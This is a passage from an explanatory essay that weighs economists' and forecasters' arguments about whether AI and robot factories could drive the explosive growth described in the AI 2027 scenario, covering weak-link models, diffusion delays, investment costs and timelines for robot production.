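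Cowen thinks much of the American economy already consists of slow, inefficient sectors that governments run or subsidise. He doesn't expect them to adopt AI quickly or use it well, and gives university faculty senates as an example. Regulators can create bottlenecks too. If AI produced ten times as many good drug ideas, the speed of approval would limit how many reached patients.

Third, Cowen argues that in some kinds of teamwork the weakest member limits the whole group's performance, and he expects that member soon to be human. Much of a smarter model's extra ability would then be wasted. He adds that people with higher IQs earn only modestly more, which suggests to him that more intelligence does not raise productivity dramatically. This is weak evidence about superintelligence, as he partly concedes, because differences in intelligence between people are small compared with the difference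 the scenario assumes.

He puts AI's contribution to annual growth at half a percentage point, a figure he calls "very much a guess". If growth rose from 2% to 2.5%, the economy would double in about 28 years instead of 35. His guess is close to the median forecast of 2.5% annual growth in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey that included academic economists and employees of AI companies.

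Cowen also argues from the historical record. American growth has rarely strayed far from 2% for long, despite depression, war and major inventions, and he doesn't think anybody fully understands why. Until somebody can explain the pattern, he would distrust any forecast far from 2%. That is a sensible starting point, but the record covers only years in which people did a large part of the work.

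AI 2027 largely accepts Cowen's account of slow institutions for ordinary life, but it puts its factories in special zones where faculty senates and drug regulators have no authority. This weakens his objection to the scenario, though his argument would still apply to anything the zones needed from outside.

### Acemoglu's lower estimate

In 2024 Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, published an estimate lower than Cowen's. He multiplied the share of tasks that AI was likely to affect by the average saving on each. According to Jones and Tonetti, he found that AI would raise growth in total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital) by less than 0.1 percentage points a year over the next decade. Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and got 0.7 points a year.

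Later estimates vary with what economists think AI will be able to do. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025) estimates that generative AI will raise American GDP by 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075. Arnon expects the boost to annual growth to peak in the early 2030s, then fade to less than 0.04 percentage points as activity shifts between sectors.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) is a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute. It presents three scenarios without saying how likely each one is. In the modest scenario, GDP in 2030 is 1.6% higher than it would have been without AI, which the paper describes as only slightly above Acemoglu's estimate. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP is growing at 15% a year. The paper compares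 the extreme scenario with several accounts of very fast growth, including AI 2027.

All three scenarios use the same task-based model, with an elasticity of 0.5, so an economist can believe in weak links without expecting low growth. Charles Jones co-wrote both this paper and the one with Tonetti. The gap between 1.6% and the extreme scenario comes mainly from how much work AI does, how widely firms use it and how much they gain from each task. The extreme scenario leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which is the main reason Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030. A version with AI 2027's robots would presumably show faster growth.

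Acemoglu's estimate concerns the AI he expected firms to use over the following decade, so even if it proves accurate, it has little bearing on a scenario that assumes superintelligence.

### When machines can do every task

The obvious reply to Jones and Tonetti is that their models extrapolate from past automation, in which each new machine took over some tasks and left others to people. AI 2027, by contrast, assumes superintelligence and highly dexterous robots. If machines could do every task, human labour would not have to limit output.

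Jones and Tonetti agree with this in theory. In their model, full automation makes output depend only on capital and its productivity, and growth explodes. They disagree with AI 2027 about how long it takes to reach that point. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones asks what would happen if AI and advanced robots could perform every task a person can. He thinks faster growth is distinctly possible, but that the large gains will come only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. In his slides, he cites self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after DARPA, the American military research agency, held its 2005 race for them.

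The blogger Bayesian Investor sets out the opposing view in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). He expects robots to do general labour as well as a typical person by around 2030, whereas he reads Jones's slower projection as putting this in the 2040s or later. He thinks this difference in timing explains almost all of their disagreement about economic growth, which he expects to reach at least 30% a year by 2040. He bases his date partly on the rapidly increasing length of the computer tasks that AI can complete. He claims this trend will carry over to physical work but doesn't show that it will.

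Bayesian Investor's better argument is that growth doesn't require machines to do every task. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some work for decades, such as caring for a confused patient with dementia overnight, running a kindergarten class and rewiring a renovated building. Bayesian Investor replies that an industrial empire could expand without automating dementia care. New factories would still need wiring, although those designed for robots should be easier to wire than an old house.

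He also claims that the elasticity stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link, but this goes too far. If energy became the scarce input, as he thinks it might, output would still depend on how well plentiful robots could make up for scarce electricity. Full automation removes labour as a weak link, but land, ores and power stations could still limit output.

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Dominic Coey explains why this exchange so rarely changes anyone's mind. Economists see production bottlenecks as serious limits, so they build models around them. Coey points out that nothing in Jones and Tonetti's model is particular to AI, and that a growth economist of ten years ago would have recognised its parts. He thinks the model is a very reasonable way to measure past automation but is unlikely to persuade someone who believes AI is a new kind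 of thing.

Coey suggests five changes to Jones and Tonetti's model, and two of them fit AI 2027 closely. One is to let researchers aim at bottlenecks. In the model, a single stock of ideas improves every task according to a fixed pattern, even though researchers would gain the most by fixing a weak link. A superintelligence planning an industrial zone would presumably work on whatever was holding it up. The other change is to let machines make people better at the tasks they still do. The model treats people and machines as substitutes within each task, so it leaves out cases such as an AI coaching a worker through an earpiece.

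Coey also proposes adding a stock of digital workers that grows with investment, and separating AI research from other research so that AI can speed up its own improvement. Finally, he suggests letting AI change how efficiently research produces new ideas, which Jones and Tonetti assume will stay the same. Each change could raise projected growth, but Coey doesn't calculate by how much. He admits that proposing extensions is vastly easier than building them, and quotes the economists' saying that "it takes a model to beat a model". AI 2027's supporters haven't produced a model of this kind for its factories either.

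The reply that full automation would remove the human weak links is also weaker for 2028 than for later years, because the superintelligence has to expand industry before it can do without people. People still install the machinery in AI 2027's first months, so they remain weak links while robot production is supposed to rise tenfold. This may not matter much if the superintelligence's coaching works very well.

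### Many robots in a slow economy

Even if Jones and Tonetti are right about GDP, factories could make robots very quickly. At the $10,000 each that Todd thinks mass production might achieve, AI 2027's 12 million robots a year would cost $120 billion, or about 0.4% of an American GDP of roughly $30 trillion. At $100,000 each, they would cost about 4%. An economy could produce that many robots without growing dramatically, especially if it made fewer cars.

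The robots' work could add more. Shulman estimates that 12 million robots would do several trillion dollars' worth of factory work a year. But he values their work at today's prices, and under the weak-link argument, each robot's work would become less valuable as robots became plentiful and other inputs stayed scarce. Its value would fall less in a zone that kept putting robots to new uses, such as building more factories.

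The weak-link argument is therefore a good reason to doubt AI 2027's claim that GDP growth becomes "stratospheric" in 2028. Most of what people buy comes from outside the zones, and the scenario doesn't describe hospitals, schools and housing improving at the same speed. The argument gives much less reason to doubt that a determined government could produce a million robots a month, since such a government would care about what its factories could build, not whether services such as haircuts had become cheaper.

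However, robot factories have weak links of their own, and a national production function with an average elasticity can't show where they are. A robot needs all its joints, so a factory that can get only half the precision gearboxes it needs can finish only half its robots, even with unlimited software and free motors, unless a superintelligence can design a robot that works without those gearboxes.

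## Why diffusion researchers expect adoption to take decades

In Jones and Tonetti's model, firms hand a task to machines as soon as machines can do it more cheaply. Real firms have often taken much longer, because a better machine is of little use until people learn to work with it and reorganize the business around it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor likewise predict that AI's transformative effects will take decades.

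Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are computer scientists, not economists. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, describes them as a professor and a PhD candidate at Princeton. Their essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, came out two weeks after AI 2027 but wasn't written as a reply to it, though they have since debated its authors several times. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor.

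The essay applies only in part to AI 2027's factories, which begin as an arms programme run by a superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, and they think superintelligence, as people usually describe it, is an incoherent idea. But they say their case for slow effects would hold however fast AI methods improved, so it directly challenges the scenario's pace.

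### Four stages with different speeds

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from the laboratory to the economy into stages. Invention produces new AI methods, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption occurs when a person or firm decides to use a product. Diffusion beyond the first users may require firms to reorganise and governments to change laws. The table draws on Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, which split the last part of the path into early adoption and adaptation.

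| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding around popular ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Studies of how much it helps professionals | Products that are capable but unreliable |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Time to learn, worries about safety |
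| Adaptation | Highly personalised software | Economic statistics | Reorganising firms, changing laws and norms |

Speeding up the first stage doesn't automatically speed up the last. Even if a superintelligence designed a good warehouse robot in an afternoon, companies would still have to reorganise their warehouses around it.

### Old statistics in courts and hospitals

The essay's most original evidence concerns decisions that can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 ways organisations use machine learning to predict what individuals will do and then make decisions about them. Courts, for example, predict whether a defendant will commit another crime, and child welfare agencies estimate the risk of maltreatment. Most of these tools use regression, a decades-old statistical method, with a few hand-picked factors. More complex methods are rare, and Narayanan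 and Kapoor found no tools that used transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models.

They conclude that AI use in these areas lags decades behind invention, and that safety is a major reason. Complicated models are harder to understand, so their failures are harder to foresee. They give the example of a tool from the health-records company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of the factors it relied on was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors use to treat sepsis, so in testing it was in effect picking out cases that doctors had already identified.

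This is a good argument for testing AI where people will use it, but it is an odd example of slow adoption, because hospitals had already adopted the tool when its faults were discovered. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves argue that human affairs contain a lot of chance that no method can predict, which may be another reason regression has lasted so long. If so, a court might gain very little by switching to a more advanced model, and we could infer little from its reluctance about how a factory would respond to a plainly better robot.

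They also think adoption is slow where safety matters less. A survey found that 40% of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but they used it for at most 3.5% of working hours. Habits and workflows take time to change, even when people can get access to a tool overnight.

### Why electric factories took 40 years

Narayanan and Kapoor's main source on economic history is Paul David's study of electrification. David found that electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station.

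The layout of factories helps explain the delay. A steam-powered plant commonly ran its machines from one engine through shafts and belts, so the machines had to stand where the shafts could reach them. An owner who replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor kept the same building and shafts, and gained little. The large gains came when owners redesigned the whole layout around the flow of production. Nobody knew in advance how to do this well, so firms in many industries had to experiment with buildings, ways of controlling the work, and methods of hiring and training people who now had more freedom in their jobs.

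Arena Magazine's *The diffusion dilemma* also argues that firms often have to redesign themselves from the ground up before a new technology pays off. Weak productivity figures soon after an invention therefore don't prove much about its eventual importance, including AI's.

Electrification is just one case, and was famously slow. The economist Paul Krugman calls it a good example but would give equal weight to the productivity boom after the Second World War, which came without radical new technologies, and to the boom from information technology, which faded disappointingly early. Productivity growth evidently doesn't follow invention after a fixed delay. The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn measured how long technologies took to reach different countries and found that the lags were shorter for newer ones. This is a reason not to simply apply electricity's 40 years to AI, although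 a technology can arrive in a country long before most firms there use it well.

History is a reason to be cautious about extreme forecasts in either direction. An IMF (2025) magazine article points out that railways, steam power and computers raised hopes and fears as far-reaching as those about AI. But *AI is not normal technology*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, objects that AI could have gradual effects at first and still turn out to be unlike earlier technologies. The objection is fair, because people had to work out how to use every earlier technology, while AI 2027 describes one that works this out for itself.

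### Why output can fall before it rises

Reorganisation can make a firm less productive for a while, even if it is a good idea. Suppose a factory has 100 workers who make 1,000 units a day. The owner assigns 20 of them to install new machines, write new procedures and train the others, which takes a year. Output falls to 800 units a day while the wage bill stays the same. Afterwards, output rises to 1,300 units a day. The factory needs eight months at that rate to make up the lost output, so it breaks even 20 months after the reorganisation began.

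The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve, after its shape on a graph. They attribute part of the dip to measurement. Official statistics count the 20 workers' hours as a cost but mostly don't count the new procedures and skills as output. Productivity therefore looks worse than it is during the investment and better than it is later, when the factory benefits from skills the statistics never recorded.

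Such a dip could happen in AI 2027 too. A car plant halfway through conversion makes neither cars nor robots, and a zone that uses most of its capacity to build more capacity has little to sell. The scenario allows only four or five months for conversion, too little for a year-long dip. But faster reorganisation would both shorten the dip and leave less lost output to recover. If good planning cut the refit in the example from twelve months to two, the factory would come out ahead after a little over three months.

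### The AI Futures Project's reply

In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI 2027 team disputes six of the essay's claims. Three are about safety policy: whether people can control AI without giving it the right goals, whether governments should give less weight to speculative risks, and whether they should prepare for distant ones. The other three, about adoption, learning and superintelligence, affect how fast industry could change.

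The AI Futures Project argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, when the most aggressive ones will determine how fast AI is adopted. A hospital had to hold meetings, pay millions of dollars and train its staff before it could use a sepsis predictor, whereas a doctor can simply open ChatGPT. The team cites a study in which 76% of doctors used it for clinical decisions and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. The team also argues that AI fits into existing work without much reorganisation because it can be used somewhat like a human assistant.

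Narayanan and Kapoor responded in September 2025 in a guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They chose not to answer every point in the reply, which they attribute to Scott Alexander, because they felt it mostly talked past them. On adoption, they wrote that "deployment is not diffusion," because what matters is how much people use a tool and what they use it for. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

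The two surveys' results for doctors differ widely, probably because they asked different questions. Neither survey is much evidence about factories. A doctor can consult ChatGPT between patients without moving a wall or retraining a nurse, but factories gained little from electricity until their owners made changes of that kind. A commenter on the AI as Normal Technology newsletter accepted several of its criticisms of adoption charts but still thought AI was spreading faster than the newsletter claimed, because AI revenue had grown at close to record speed. Revenue is better evidence of use than the number of people with accounts, but it comes mostly from software, so it is also weak evidence about factories.

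The AI Futures Project largely concedes the distinction. It says its case depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces, and it acknowledges "more barriers" in industry, especially if AI has to build robots and refit factories. It thinks these barriers can be overcome with intellectual and bureaucratic help from AI, but refers readers elsewhere for the reasons. The reply therefore makes a much stronger case that officials and programmers will use AI quickly than that car plants can change quickly.

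It also objects to the exclusion of military AI, and its argument is the stronger one on this point. An army in an arms race may accept risks that a hospital would not, so a forecast that leaves out armies can't show that AI 2027's arms programme would be slow.

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, whereas AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned superhuman chess in a few hours by playing against itself. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after ten or twenty hours. In its view, the cars took so long because current AI needs far more examples than a person does. If future systems learn more from each example, they might not need decades to master such tasks.

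A reader of the reply, who had taught adults to ride motorcycles, doubted that this was the whole explanation. Beginners steer correctly without instruction, using movements they couldn't describe, so they may be drawing on abilities that evolution gave them. More seriously, the reply doesn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor's point that driverless cars were slow to arrive because mistakes are dangerous, so companies could expand each round of testing only a little beyond the last. Even if a car learned to drive in ten hours, the company would still have to show that it kills fewer people than human drivers do. Because fatal accidents are rare, proving this takes a great many miles, however capable the car is.

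Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI could greatly outperform people who use AI tools, except in a few areas such as chess. The AI Futures Project sees no reason to think the limits of ability are close to the human level. It says people in every field have mistaken the current champion for the best possible one. But even if the project is right, an AI with better ideas than anyone else would still have to put them into practice.

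The two sides disagree most over what happens when AI improves itself. The AI Futures Project regards this as the key question. Narayanan and Kapoor barely discuss it, because they think the bottlenecks lie outside the AI and a better technical design can't remove them. They admit in a footnote to their guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

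In November 2025 the two teams published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Three members of the AI 2027 team expect AI to transform the world radically within a decade, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual improvement from year to year. They may disagree more about timing than about where AI is heading. One reader, in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, takes Narayanan to expect something very like human-level AI over the next few decades.

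### What a superintelligent manager could speed up

Past technologies spread slowly because people had to learn how to use them, reorganise their work and replace old buildings and machines. A superintelligent manager would help with some of these tasks much more than others.

AI should make learning much faster. During electrification, each factory had to discover a good layout for itself or copy one from a rival. If copies of one AI ran every plant in a zone, a lesson from one plant could reach all the others the same day. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that lessons would spread this easily, because firms guard their data and much of what they know isn't written down. That is a serious obstacle for an AI company selling to thousands of separate firms, but much less of one for a planner that controls all the factories and can watch the workers through their headsets. The planner would still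 have to wait for some results. Engineers can run a gearbox harder than normal to estimate whether it would survive a year of use, but they can't be sure without running it for a year.

The AI manager would probably save the most time on reorganisation. Managers in an ordinary firm have to persuade colleagues, bargain with staff and retrain people who liked the old way of working. The AI-coached newcomers in AI 2027's zones need little retraining and have no old routine to defend. But the AI has no authority outside the zones, so an independent supplier of bearings would have to change its own business, perhaps for a customer it doesn't expect to last.

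How quickly capital could be replaced is harder to judge. Much of the past delay was a choice, since owners had little reason to scrap a building that still worked. A planner with trillions of dollars could scrap it at once, but would then need a new building and new machines, and better management can speed up construction only so much.

Suppose that learning and reorganising took up 30 of electrification's 40 years and building took the other ten. If AI made the first part twenty times as fast and the second part twice as fast, the process would take six and a half years, most of it construction. If AI made building ten times as fast instead, it would take two and a half. Nobody has split up the historical delay in this way, so these figures are only an illustration, but they show why the 40-year record isn't enough to settle the argument. Critics of AI 2027 also have to show that a large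 part of the delay was physical rather than human, and supporters have to show the opposite.

### Could new firms bypass the slow ones?

Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a blog post about Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, suggests how supporters of fast change might reply. Nobody may need to persuade slow firms to change, because a few early adopters could outcompete everyone else. These could be nimble start-ups, countries with little regulation, or companies that ignore the rules as Uber ignored taxi laws. AI 2027's zones are an extreme version of this, with both new firms and new rules.

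Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence against the idea that neglecting safety helps companies compete comes from self-driving cars. Waymo, which they describe as cautious, leads the industry. Cruise was more aggressive and had a worse safety record, and it lost its licence and closed. Uber had a lax safety culture and had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety helped to cause these outcomes, and in this industry they are probably right. But these companies needed permission to drive on public streets. A robot factory endangers mainly its own workers, and in AI 2027 the government that could close it wants the robots, though this doesn't settle whether that government could lawfully set aside its own rules.

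Scale is a bigger problem for the bypass argument. New firms that began with 1% of an industry's output and doubled every year would need between six and seven years to match the industry's original size. In AI 2027, OpenBrain avoids this wait by buying a tenth of the American car factories, but then it isn't really bypassing the incumbents. It inherits factories laid out for cars, much as the early owners of electric motors kept factories laid out for steam. To change industry in months, OpenBrain would have to buy existing factories and reorganise them almost immediately.

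### If AI has to learn on the job

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that slow adoption could slow progress toward superintelligence. Narayanan writes in his slides that learning from the internet is over and AI now has to learn by doing. A self-driving car, for example, improves by driving in more varied conditions, but it is allowed to drive in them only once it can be trusted there. If most valuable skills are like this, each improvement in AI has to wait for people to adopt the previous one.

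Second Thoughts points out that AI 2027 assumes an AI company can develop superintelligence in near isolation. Programming and AI research seem suited to this, because a computer can run the code and check the result within minutes. It is much less certain that an AI that had mastered them would learn factory work quickly. Second Thoughts says general skills might carry over, but nobody has yet seen an AI go from mastering those fields to doing factory work.

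The assumption that superintelligence exists answers part of this argument, because a system better than every human expert has somehow learned what the experts know. It might not know things that no expert has discovered, such as how to make a new kind of robot hand by the million. The zones would be a good place to learn this, and caution at hospitals and law firms elsewhere wouldn't slow that learning.

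The argument is a stronger objection to the order of events in AI 2027. Alexander's case for sudden change depends on superintelligence arriving while most of the economy is still working the old way. If AI can become that capable only by first working in factories, warehouses and building sites, many firms will already have reorganised around it before superintelligence arrives. There would be more robots to start with and fewer easy improvements left to make, and some of the growth that AI 2027 places in 2028 would have been spread over earlier years.

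## The view that explosive growth is possible but would take years or decades

Some researchers who expect AI to spread through ordinary jobs before it becomes superintelligent also expect it to cause explosive growth. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, two AI forecasters, are convinced that the economy will one day double every year or two, according to the description of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. That is close to the pace AI 2027 gives its zones. But they expect the necessary AI in 2045 or later, and doubt that it will come from AI rapidly improving itself.

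### Workers that an economy can build

A country can spend part of its output on more machines, but it can't buy more adults of working age. In their 2023 review of the arguments, *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu say this makes labour special. If labour accounts for 70% of production, as they assume, doubling the machines alone raises output by only about 23%, while doubling both machines and workers doubles output. AI and robots that could replace people would let a country double both, and the extra output would pay for still more of each.

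Erdil and Besiroglu work out how cheap these artificial workers would have to be. Even if technology never improved, they find, output would grow by more than 30% a year as long as:

c ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

Here c is the cost of enough computing power to do one worker's job, and s is the share of output that the economy invests. They put c at about $15,000, using 2023 hardware prices and a rough estimate of how much computation a human brain does. The economy would then need to invest 20% of its output, which Western countries have done in the past. A higher estimate of the brain's computation would make c ten times as large, and the economy would have to invest all of its output.

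They leave the price of robots out of their calculation, which is a large omission for factories. The table applies their formula to an economy in which every artificial worker also needs a robot body, at the two prices Todd used for humanoids.

| What each worker needs | Cost per worker | Share of output invested to grow 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power only | $15,000 | 20% |
| Computing power and a $10,000 robot | $25,000 | 29% |
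| Computing power and a $100,000 robot | $115,000 | 83% |

No country invests 83% of its output. A robot that worked day and night could replace several people, which would lower the cost per worker, but the formula also ignores wear. Erdil and Besiroglu note that if equipment lost 30% of its value each year, the required investment in the first row would rise from 20% to 40% of output. Todd's robots would wear out at about that rate, since they last three years. Growth of this kind therefore needs cheap, durable robots. To double every year, as AI 2027's zones would, an economy investing 20% of its output would need workers that cost around $4,000 each, including the body.

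So far technology has been held constant. If some of the extra output pays for research, every machine and worker becomes more productive, and growth can keep accelerating. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that, even with new ideas becoming harder to find, growth would accelerate if doubling all the machines, buildings and artificial workers raised output by only about 60%. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) reaches a similar result with data in place of research. In that model, accumulating data or capital alone produces only finite growth, but when both accumulate, each speeds up the other until output becomes infinite.

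Accelerating growth can stay slow for a long time, though. Suppose output takes 20 years to double and each later doubling takes 16% less time than the one before. Output would become infinite after 125 years, but after 50 years it would still take about 12 years to double. The theory alone therefore doesn't establish the fast start that AI 2027 needs in 2028.

### Nine objections and their odds

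Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine reasons AI that could do most or all human work might still not produce growth of 30% a year. They give each a verbal rating that stands for a range of probabilities.

| Objection | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Regulation holds AI back | 10–33% |
| Land, energy or capital can't expand fast enough | 10–33% |
| Automation arrives too gradually | 10–33% |
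| AI is too hard to control for firms to rely on it | 10–33% |
| Official statistics miss the growth | 10–33% |
| Research proves harder than expected | 1–10% |
| People prefer goods and services that come from humans | 1–10% |
| Earlier inventions didn't accelerate growth | 1–10% |
| The laws of physics set a limit | 1–10% |

Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not (33–66%) if such AI arrives, and they call anything under 20% unreasonably low. If the first four objections each had a 20% chance of being right and were independent, there would be a 59% chance that at least one was right. Erdil and Besiroglu think the chance is lower because the objections tend to be right or wrong together. If a huge number of clever AI systems can get round one bottleneck, they can probably get round others. Kokotajlo relies on much the same idea when he uses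 a single multiplier to account for every obstacle.

They find gradual automation more convincing than most of the other objections, partly because general-purpose robots may be much harder to develop than software. But they think the slowest plausible transition would take 30 or 40 years, with most of the growth coming near the end.

They estimate that the world could use about a thousand times as much energy as it does now and build on nearly a hundred times as much land. Factories and equipment take time to build, but China's economy grew by about 10% a year for a long period and by about 15% at its fastest. Explosive growth, at 30% a year, would be only twice that peak rate, and AI could help with the building. This is a reasonable argument for 30% growth, but a much weaker one for a zone whose economy doubles every year, which would have to grow nearly seven times as fast as China at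 its peak.

They also doubt that governments could hold AI back for decades. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting certain machines, but smugglers got people, machines and blueprints out.

All these probabilities are for the whole century. If regulators or slow robot development delayed the boom by ten years, Erdil and Besiroglu's forecast could still be right, but AI 2027's would be wrong. Someone could accept every probability in the table and still consistently think a transformation in 2028 is extremely unlikely.

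### Paying for haste

Erdil and Besiroglu, who worked at the research organisation Epoch AI when they wrote the review, found that modest delays in investment would reduce growth only a little. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) includes such delays in a fuller simulation, which anyone can run online.

GATE has three parts that form a loop. The first turns spending on chips, data centres and research into "effective compute", a measure that counts better software as extra computing power. The second uses effective compute to calculate how many tasks AI can do and how many digital workers are available for each. The third combines AI, people and capital to produce output. An imaginary planner then decides how much output people should consume and how much to invest in AI or other equipment, and the loop begins again.

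The planner faces adjustment costs: expanding faster makes each new piece of capacity more expensive. A country that adds 5% to its factories in a year can probably find enough experienced builders. To double them in a year, it would have to pay for overtime, train new crews and outbid other buyers for machine tools. The planner therefore spreads investment over a longer period. GATE applies these costs to both computing hardware and ordinary capital.

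An AI planner in AI 2027's zones would face the same problem, but GATE can't show how severe it would be, because users choose the size of the adjustment costs. They can see how much a given cost slows growth, but they have to guess how much of it a superintelligent manager could avoid.

Epoch acknowledges other limits of the model, two of which matter for factories. GATE has a single range of tasks and doesn't separate manual work from mental work, so it will overstate growth if robots lag far behind software. It also leaves out productivity gains from research on anything other than AI, such as a better gearbox invented by a superintelligence, which makes it understate growth. In addition, the planner knows the future unless the user switches on an option for uncertainty, and real investors might be more hesitant.

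### More workers or more research?

Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* against AI 2027's premise that the boom will begin with a burst of research inside data centres. American output per hour of work grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. They attribute only about a fifth of that growth to research, about half to giving workers more equipment, and much of the rest to better management, practice and the spread of existing methods. Since the economy spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, they think AI will add far more value by doing ordinary jobs than by doing research. The larger economy could then reinvest its output and perhaps grow at least ten times as fast as today's.

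The historical shares measure what human researchers contributed, which may be a poor guide to what millions of tireless AI researchers could do. Erdil and Barnett accept that automating research alone would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. The half that came from equipment is a better argument against AI 2027's pace, because a new design for a machine tool adds nothing to output until somebody builds the tool.

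They also argue that research is harder to automate than it looks. They list 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judge that only six need abstract reasoning alone. Just one of those six is among the five most important tasks, which include handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. AI that could do the whole job could do most other jobs too, so they expect several disruptive waves of automation before any explosive growth. The argument is convincing for medicine, but AI research happens mostly on computers, so AI could still automate it first, as in AI 2027.

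Erdil has come to expect automation sooner. In *AI Timelines*, a discussion with Kokotajlo and Ajeya Cotra, his median estimate was that AI could do 99% of remote jobs in 40 years, while Kokotajlo's was four. By April 2025, in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) put the full automation of remote work about 20 years away. That October, in *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) called the automation of all human labour inevitable. By then they had a commercial interest in the subject, as Fortune had reported that all three were joining Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work.

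Most of those 20 years are spent waiting for AI to become good enough. If superintelligence is assumed to arrive in 2028, Erdil's dates don't show that factories would need until the 2040s. Erdil and Barnett's expectation that AI will take over jobs gradually, which they think could take "several years or even decades", would still count against AI 2027.

Inference Magazine's *Review: AI 2027* criticises the scenario directly from a similar position. It expects AI to raise productivity more than earlier technologies did, and sooner, but calls AI 2027's pace of automation unprecedented. According to the review, most industrial revolutions added between half a percentage point and one percentage point a year to total factor productivity for decades. The review also doubts that a leading AI company could be earning $120 billion a year by mid-2027, since OpenAI expected to reach that level only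 in 2029. This doubt looks weaker now that Axios, citing unnamed sources, has published *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (September 2026). However, neither revenue figure is strong evidence of how quickly a car plant could be refitted.

### How long AI would need people

In Asterisk, Cotra and Lee debate a milestone that Cotra calls self-sufficient AI. It would require enough robots, mines, power stations and chip plants for AI to keep expanding even if every human died. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

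Lee bases his caution on robots he has reported on. Six years before the debate, he visited George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, boxes on wheels that carried lunches along pavements at four miles an hour. They worked so well that he expected to see them everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still far from ubiquitous. Lee isn't sure exactly why, but he suspects that they needed more repairs and human help than their thin profits could cover. Waymo's driverless cars now work too, but he expects the company will need years more to build enough of them and get permission to use them.

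These examples are why he allows 10 to 20 years between a capable prototype and 100 million robots. Starship is only partial evidence about a wartime robot programme, because a government that badly wanted robots wouldn't care about thin profits. It would still care about repairs, because robots that break down every week need many spare parts and mechanics.

Cotra replies that the robots may already have started to multiply. Manufacturers make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids a year, and if poor software is what makes them useless, better AI could use them right away. She asks Lee whether he would extrapolate the trend, as people do for solar panels, once everyone agreed that the bodies were good enough and production was doubling every year. Lee agrees that costs become predictable at that point but says durability doesn't. Ten years ago Waymo's software could handle 99% of situations,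 and predicting when it would reach 99.99% proved very hard.

Cotra's hypothetical trend fits Lee's timeline better than it seems to. If factories made 10,000 good robots this year and doubled production annually, they would need about 13 years to build 100 million, which is well within his range. To get there sooner, production would have to grow faster than that of solar panels or batteries usually has, or AI would have to manage with fewer robots. Cotra also thinks AI might skip humanoids by inventing tiny machines modelled on living cells, but Lee suspects that would take decades too.

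Lee's forecast allows for enormous growth before AI can do without people. He expects cheap specialised robots to do 95% to 99% of a job while a person carries parts to them or fixes them. If people did only the remaining 1% to 5%, the same workforce could support 20 to 100 times as much production, provided the machines had been built. AI 2027 depends on something like this in 2028, when people still work in its factories. Lee's 50-year median for self-sufficient AI is therefore weak evidence against the scenario's first year, and his doubts about durability are stronger evidence.

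They largely agree on what would change their minds. Lee would shorten his timeline if humanoids quickly became numerous, cheap and easy to repair, even if their hands were clumsy, because people could redesign machines with bigger knobs. Cotra would watch how fast robot hands improve. She also wants someone to map the whole chain of production behind AI and count the people it depends on, who she guesses number in the tens of millions.

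### Working out what AI could build

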